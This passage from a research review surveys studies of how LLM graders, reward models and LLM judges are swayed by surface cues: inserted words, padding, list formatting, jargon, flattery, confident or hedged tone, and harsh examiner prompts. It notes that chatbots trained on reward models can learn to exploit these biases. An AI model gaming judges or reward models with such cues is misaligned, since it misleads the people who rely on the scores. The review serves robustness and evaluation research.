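| Response matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
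| Response matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating a response lowered its score, unlike in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. Retelling the scenario is a better test of length because it made responses 77% longer without exact repetition. It had no effect on the average score.

Spelling errors had little effect on scores until they changed more than 30% of the characters, at which point people can barely read the text. Simplifying the language lowered scores slightly, but the simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter, so they may have lost some content.

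The stock phrase, a promise to handle the situation "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", is the closest to an inserted modifier. Such a promise might deserve some credit, since the test measures personal and professional skills. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such phrase, and note that students memorise them. The standard deviation also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones.

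These averages show how padding affects scores overall, but not whether an attacker could find a word that works. An addition that raised 50 scores and lowered 50 others by the same amount would have an effect size of zero. Filighera and colleagues, by contrast, counted an attack as successful if any one of several hundred versions fooled the grader. Very small effects are also hard to interpret. For example, changing 10% of the characters seemed to raise scores slightly, but this may be chance.

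Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test. They studied only their own system and recommend similar tests of others. Older models have also handled mismatched answers less well. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports that language models in a competition rated some garbled answers and some answers to the wrong question as acceptable, though other models had written most of the answers.

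### Small edits to science answers

Deng and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on SciEntsBank. The model was 76% accurate with two labels and 57% accurate with five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often labelled partly correct answers as correct and irrelevant ones as partly correct.

The researchers then used a program to alter the pupils' answers. Paraphrasing an answer or adding hyphens had little effect on accuracy or raised it slightly. Typing errors, text-scanning errors and added uninformative words lowered accuracy, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it the most.

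Of these edits, adding words is the closest to the original insertions. But accuracy is measured on both right and wrong answers, so the drop doesn't show that the model accepted more wrong ones. It may have rejected right answers that had become harder to understand.

The failures that Deng and colleagues describe for synonyms are of this second kind. In one, the program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", which is no longer correct, so the model was right to reject it. In another, the program turned an answer about the hardness of topaz into near-nonsense containing the words "none others them same materials". The model rejected this too, but its justification included the false claim that the pupil had named quartz.

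A prompted grader can also credit a pupil with ideas that are missing from the answer. When Deng and colleagues replaced every answer with the single word "solution", Qwen labelled 4.6% of them correct and another 5% partly correct. In one case, it credited the pupil with explaining why the solutions in two cups had the same mass, an explanation it had apparently taken from the question and the reference answer. An inserted word that hints at the right idea might lead a grader to make the same mistake, even if the word has no special link to correct answers in any training set.

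Qwen seems less robust than Walsh and Ivan's system, but there are several possible reasons:

- **Model:** Qwen 2.5 is older than the GPT-5 series, and Walsh and Ivan cite evidence that more capable models handle typing errors better.
- **Task:** A science answer of one or two sentences may depend on a single word. A response of 54 words about teamwork can lose several and still show what the student would do.
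- **Edit:** Replacing a word can remove the content that earns the mark, while an extra sentence leaves the original response intact.
- **Scoring:** Qwen had to choose a label directly, so a small change could move an answer across a boundary. Walsh and Ivan's regression combines several features into a score.

Running both systems on both sets of answers would show which of these matters most.

Deng and colleagues also used disagreement between ten runs to decide which answers a person should grade. With two labels, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% reduced the share of answers the model graded from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%. These figures imply that the model had correctly graded only about half of the additional answers left to a person, so disagreement was a useful warning. But if an inserted word fools the model in nearly every run, the runs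 will agree and this method won't catch the error.

### Informal and non-native English

Instructions to mark only the content don't always stop style from affecting the grade. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made versions with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. They told the graders, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, not to penalise any of these. The table shows how many points out of ten the essays lost on average.

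| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same changes had little effect in mathematics and programming, where a model can check the answer more easily. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that pretraining has taught the models to associate informal language with poor content, but they did not test this. The study used only 20 essays, all written for it, and an informal rewrite can weaken an argument without changing its main points.

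*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that language models mark grammar and writing conventions more harshly than human raters. Switching from a fine-tuned classifier to a prompted grader might therefore replace one unfair penalty with another for pupils with language difficulties.

One reason may be that models don't assess each criterion separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) looked for patterns of activity inside 25 models that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model scored an essay with a known weakness. For an essay with poor grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern changed the score only about 2% more than strengthening the pattern for another criterion. These models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models schools use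 may separate the criteria better.

### Agreement with human raters

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored answers to the ten ASAP-SAS questions. GPT-style models agreed less closely with human raters than models like BERT. The abstract gives the difference as 0.37, but this figure comes from a coefficient on a transformed scale and isn't a simple difference in kappa, the measure of agreement. If a BERT-like model had a kappa of 0.77, the analysis would predict about 0.56 for a GPT-style model. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of such effects but not their size.

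The analysis covers both prompted and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. The best results from prompting alone came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Hardy describes even those results as far worse than the 2012 baselines.

Questions about reading passages were harder for the models than science questions. One reading question asked for a character trait of a girl called Rose and a supporting detail from the story. Human raters agreed almost perfectly on this question (kappa 0.97), but GPT-4 reached only 0.50. When Hardy repeated some of the experiments on a small scale, models often accepted the adjective "frustrated" as a trait, although it describes a passing emotion.

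To illustrate how sensitive models are to wording, Hardy had ChatGPT score the same third-grade story twice in May 2024, changing only the description of the pupil from "White" to "Black". The score fell from 1 out of 2 to 0. The two scores could differ by chance, so this single comparison is weak evidence of how often wording changes a score. The test also changed the teacher's prompt, not the pupil's answer.

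### The examiner's wording

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested the examiner's wording on a much larger scale, using the programming exams of 570 students. With a neutral prompt, the best model's scores differed from the average of two human graders' scores by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two graders differed from each other by 2.61 points.

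The researchers then added a short introduction telling the model to be a harsh marker. The average error rose to at least 8 points in 14 of 17 models with downloadable weights, and three gave almost every student zero. Two sentences about withholding marks caused most of the increase, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 1.86 to 2.75 points and GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43. On a second exam, the same introduction improved the grading of seven of the 17 models, which had previously been too generous.

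A stricter prompt can therefore change which answers are so close to the pass mark that one added word might get them accepted. Fine-tuning on about 3,900 marked examples almost removed the models' sensitivity to harsh instructions. But the fine-tuned models again learn from a few thousand marked answers, so they could also pick up cues like "higher".

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found much more stability. Six model configurations graded answers to 24 exam questions, and 95.6% of the variation in scores came from which answer was being graded, while 0.2% came from which model graded it. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. This agreement doesn't show that the models responded to the right things, since their scores would agree just as well if every model gave extra credit for the same adjective.

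### The missing insertion test

No one appears to have repeated the adjective and adverb insertions on a prompted model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers could do so with the 249 incorrect answers in SciEntsBank's unseen-answers test set and the original word list, with negations removed. People would need to check that the altered answers the model marked correct were still wrong.

The test would be cheap to run. At 500 versions per answer, the model would have to grade about 125,000 answers. Rangel and Davalos put the cost of scoring 1,000 essays with Gemma 4, a mid-sized open model, at 29 cents. At that rate the whole test would cost about $36, and probably less because science answers are much shorter than essays.

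Random variation is a more serious problem. A fine-tuned BERT grader normally returns the same label each time, but a prompted model may not. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer 1% of the time by chance. If the researchers grade 500 versions of that answer independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even if the inserted words have no effect. They would have to grade the unaltered answer equally often and compare the acceptance rates. They should also choose the most successful words on one set of answers and test them on another.

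The researchers could also insert the words into correct answers and run a fine-tuned BERT grader on all the altered answers. If associations in SciEntsBank explain why "higher" and "complete" fooled BERT, those words should be little or no better than others at fooling a model that never trained on the dataset. If they fool both graders equally often, the cause is more likely something the graders share, such as patterns learned in pretraining or difficulty with partly correct answers.

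## Language models that judge other models' answers and scientific papers

Language models also judge chatbot answers and papers submitted to conferences. As with the inserted "immediately", a change in wording can change the score even when the content stays the same. It is harder to say when this is a mistake, because each answer has one right label under the SciEntsBank marking rules, but no rule determines the best reply to a question like "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" If readers find a list easier to use than a paragraph, a judge that scores the list higher may be right.

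### Two kinds of judge

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Its developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question in which one answer carries the label "better". If the model scores the two answers s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the probability that the first is better is

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

Training raises this probability for the answers labelled better. The formula is a softmax with two options, so a cue can change a close decision, as it can in a grader. For example, if two answers have equal scores and technical terms add 0.5 to one, its probability rises from 50% to 62%. Developers often use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, which can then learn to produce whatever the reward model overvalues, even if it doesn't help the user.

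Like the prompted graders of student work, a prompted LLM judge receives instructions and one or two texts, and writes a score or verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare chatbots. Outsiders usually can't inspect the judge's training data, whereas some reward models have public training data in which researchers can count how often a feature appears.

### Length, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both kinds of judge on five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the results to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should be present in both. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

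Four reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models therefore had a slight preference against jargon, much weaker than people's. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Independent choices made at these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models matched people's preferences no better than unrelated guesses would.

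Lists were different because people liked them about as often as the reward models did. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and they disagreed with people on only about 13% of pairs. Without the human judgements, this preference would have looked like the worst of the five biases. Three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on flattery. They chose the answer that agreed more with the user in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

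All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at those in which only one answer had a given feature. The answer with a list was preferred 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Log-odds allow a comparison with the counts of words in correct and incorrect science answers. They are ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 for lists and ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 for jargon, compared with 1.88 for "higher" and 0.73 for "small". The link between jargon and preference is therefore about a tenth as strong as the link between "higher" and correctness, although a large training set can teach a model even weak associations.

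The counts don't fully explain which features the models overvalued. The tilt was stronger for lists than for jargon, yet the models overvalued jargon more. The researchers also don't report a similar tilt towards long or vague answers, which the models overvalued too. The word "better" was a similar exception among the science answers.

### Training against the features

To correct the reward models, the researchers used a form of counterfactual augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. They needed only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature.

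The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
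| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models chose answers with each of these features less often, but there is clear evidence that they moved closer to human preferences only for vagueness and jargon. Average disagreement with human preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

These new pairs always attach the feature to the worse answer, which teaches the model to penalise it, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten film reviews balanced a word across both labels. A penalty suits jargon, which people disliked in this test, but not lists, which they liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues also attribute the two increases in disagreement to overcorrection, though both could be due to chance.

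### Padding and formatting

Prompted judges differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was meant to be a padded version of the other, with more words but no new facts. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge unaffected by padding should score about zero.

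The table gives this score for a simple prompt and for a combined method, which asks the judge to reason step by step and rate the answers on five criteria. The combined method then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The last two columns show how often the judge matched human verdicts on 400 other pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers.

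| Judge | Length score, simple | Length score, combined | Agreement with people, simple | Agreement with people, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of such tests. Only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly outside that range, although the gap between Llama and Claude is large enough to suggest that they really differ.

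Longer answers can also be better. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those that rewarded padding could usually detect missing content.

Soumik compared four mitigations with the simple prompt on each of the five judges, making 20 comparisons. Even if no mitigation had any effect, about one in 20 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant after this correction in both of Soumik's analyses. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 65.2%, a gain that remained significant in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not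 in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004).

These gains in agreement with people didn't come from ignoring length, since the combined method raised the length score of every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, reversing the order lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

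Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the judges strongly favoured answers with headings, bullet points and bold type over answers with the same content but without that formatting, with scores of +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, the same four judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them was Soumik, so their choices are a rough standard for how much formatting should count. The preference was much weaker for creative writing than for mathematics and factual questions, where structure may help a reader.

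### Papers that sound sure of themselves

Some scientists use language models to help review papers, and some conferences have explored doing so. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as reviewers respond to a confident tone. They took 504 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, and instructed it to keep every claim, number and citation.

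The two versions differ mainly in hedges, such as "may", "suggests" and "likely", and boosters, such as "clearly", "certainly" and "demonstrates". In one passage, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess" in the hesitant version.

Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance. The last two columns of the table show how often a reviewer accepted one version of a paper and rejected the other.

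| Reviewer | Original, average | Confident, average | Hesitant, average | Only confident version accepted | Only hesitant version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
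| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher average scores than the hesitant ones. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed their decisions, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Some of the other models' changes are random, since a model may score the same paper differently on different runs. Gemini's scores vary the most, and its decisions often changed in both directions, though about one and a half times as often in favour of the confident version. Claude's decisions favoured the confident version 21.0% of the time and the hesitant one 2.8% of the time, a gap that random variation can't plausibly explain.

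Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their results better support a penalty for hedging. The original papers were already fairly confident, with 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, so the hesitant versions were much further from normal academic prose. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two reviewers, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and significantly lower with Claude and Gemini.

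A follow-up experiment with three of the reviewers tested hedges and boosters separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters from those versions made a significant difference only with Claude. Adding boosters to the hesitant versions also lowered the scores from all three, perhaps because a sentence that is both tentative and certain reads badly. Of these edits, this one is the closest to inserting adverbs in a science answer.

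Hedging may also change the content. Writing that a method "appears to" work claims less than writing that it works, and a reviewer could reasonably consider the hedged paper a weaker contribution. The researchers relied on automated measures to check that the content stayed the same. On a measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895. The hesitant versions' score rose to 0.935 when hedges and boosters were excluded from the comparison. But both versions of each paper were based on the same experiments, yet all six reviewers rated the evidence higher in the confident version.

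The researchers also compared versions with vocabulary and phrasing typical of native and non-native English writers, and found no significant difference in any reviewer's overall scores. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, by contrast, non-native phrasing lowered student essay scores by about one point out of ten. The results may differ because the non-native papers were still written in grammatical, publishable English, or because the models were newer.

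Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human reviewers on the original papers, and came closer to their average than another human reviewer typically did. But its decisions depended more on tone than any other reviewer's.

### Seven edits and a human check

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested a wider range of cues on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They made two versions of each of seven edits, one favourable and one unfavourable. Seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, scored the answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B gave the unedited answers an average score of 5.84, and the table shows how the edits changed that average.

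| Edit | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Change, favourable | Change, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | note that most reviewers liked it | note that most did not | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | note naming a favourably viewed group | note naming an extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | plausible reference added | "citation needed" added | +0.02 | −0.79 |
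| Length | a few more words | shortened | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Revision | note that it was carefully revised | note that no human reviewed it | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-4:" in front | "GPT-2:" in front | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | neutral, scholarly words | emotional words | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavourable edits generally had more effect than favourable ones for all seven judges. Even a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered its score, perhaps because any such note looks out of place.

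The edit to tone is the most relevant to inserted adjectives. One edited answer, about a man lying on moss in a forest, included the phrases "wretched, damp moss" and "miserable forest". Such emotional wording had almost no effect on the average score. As with Walsh and Ivan's averages, this doesn't rule out that particular adjectives raise the scores of particular answers.

Only the edits to length and tone rewrite the prose. For each of these, graduate students in computer science compared 250 edited answers with the originals on a scale where 3 means equal quality. Average ratings for accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality were between 2.94 and 3.02, and on each measure the students rated the edited answer lower at most 6.3% of the time. All the averages were within 0.3 of 3, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent.

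They repeated the check for four of the other edits, leaving out the source label, and got much the same result. This is weaker evidence that the judges were wrong to respond to the notes. People who see both versions side by side can easily tell that the answer is the same, but the judge gets only one version. When an answer is hard to check, a report that most reviewers found it unhelpful could also be legitimate evidence.

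### Changing the score from inside the model

To find where the cue takes effect, Xu and colleagues recorded the vector of the last token before the score in each of Llama's 32 layers. They compared these vectors for edited and unedited answers, focusing on edits that had changed the score by at least two points. In layer 25, five directions accounted for at least 83% of the variation in these differences for each type of edit they analysed.

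A measure of how well one direction separates affected answers from unedited ones rose from 0.71 in layer 5 to 0.95 in layer 31. Part of this separation comes from the method, because the researchers fitted the direction to affected answers whose vectors were already unusually far from the unedited ones. The planted actor names in GPT-2 also had their most direct effect on the label in late layers.

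A direction that accompanies low scores doesn't necessarily cause them. To test this, the researchers changed the vector h in one layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the direction for unfavourable citation notes to unedited answers shifted the scores by 1.62 points on average, compared with 0.21 for random directions of the same size. Using the direction for a different type of edit produced a little under half the normal effect, so the types seem to share part of a mechanism.

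Subtracting the direction from affected answers moved their scores back towards the originals. On answers the researchers had not used to find the direction, the subtraction removed 54% of the score difference for citation notes, 51% for reviewers' opinions and 45% for revision notes. Having a language model rewrite the text to neutralise the cue removed only 9 to 15%.

Xu and colleagues present the intervention as a test of cause, not as a ready-to-use fix. It requires access to the model's internal vectors, and they applied it only to answers whose scores they knew had fallen by at least two points. In ordinary use, nobody would have an unedited copy of the answer to show whether its score had fallen. Applying the intervention to every answer might also raise scores that should be low.
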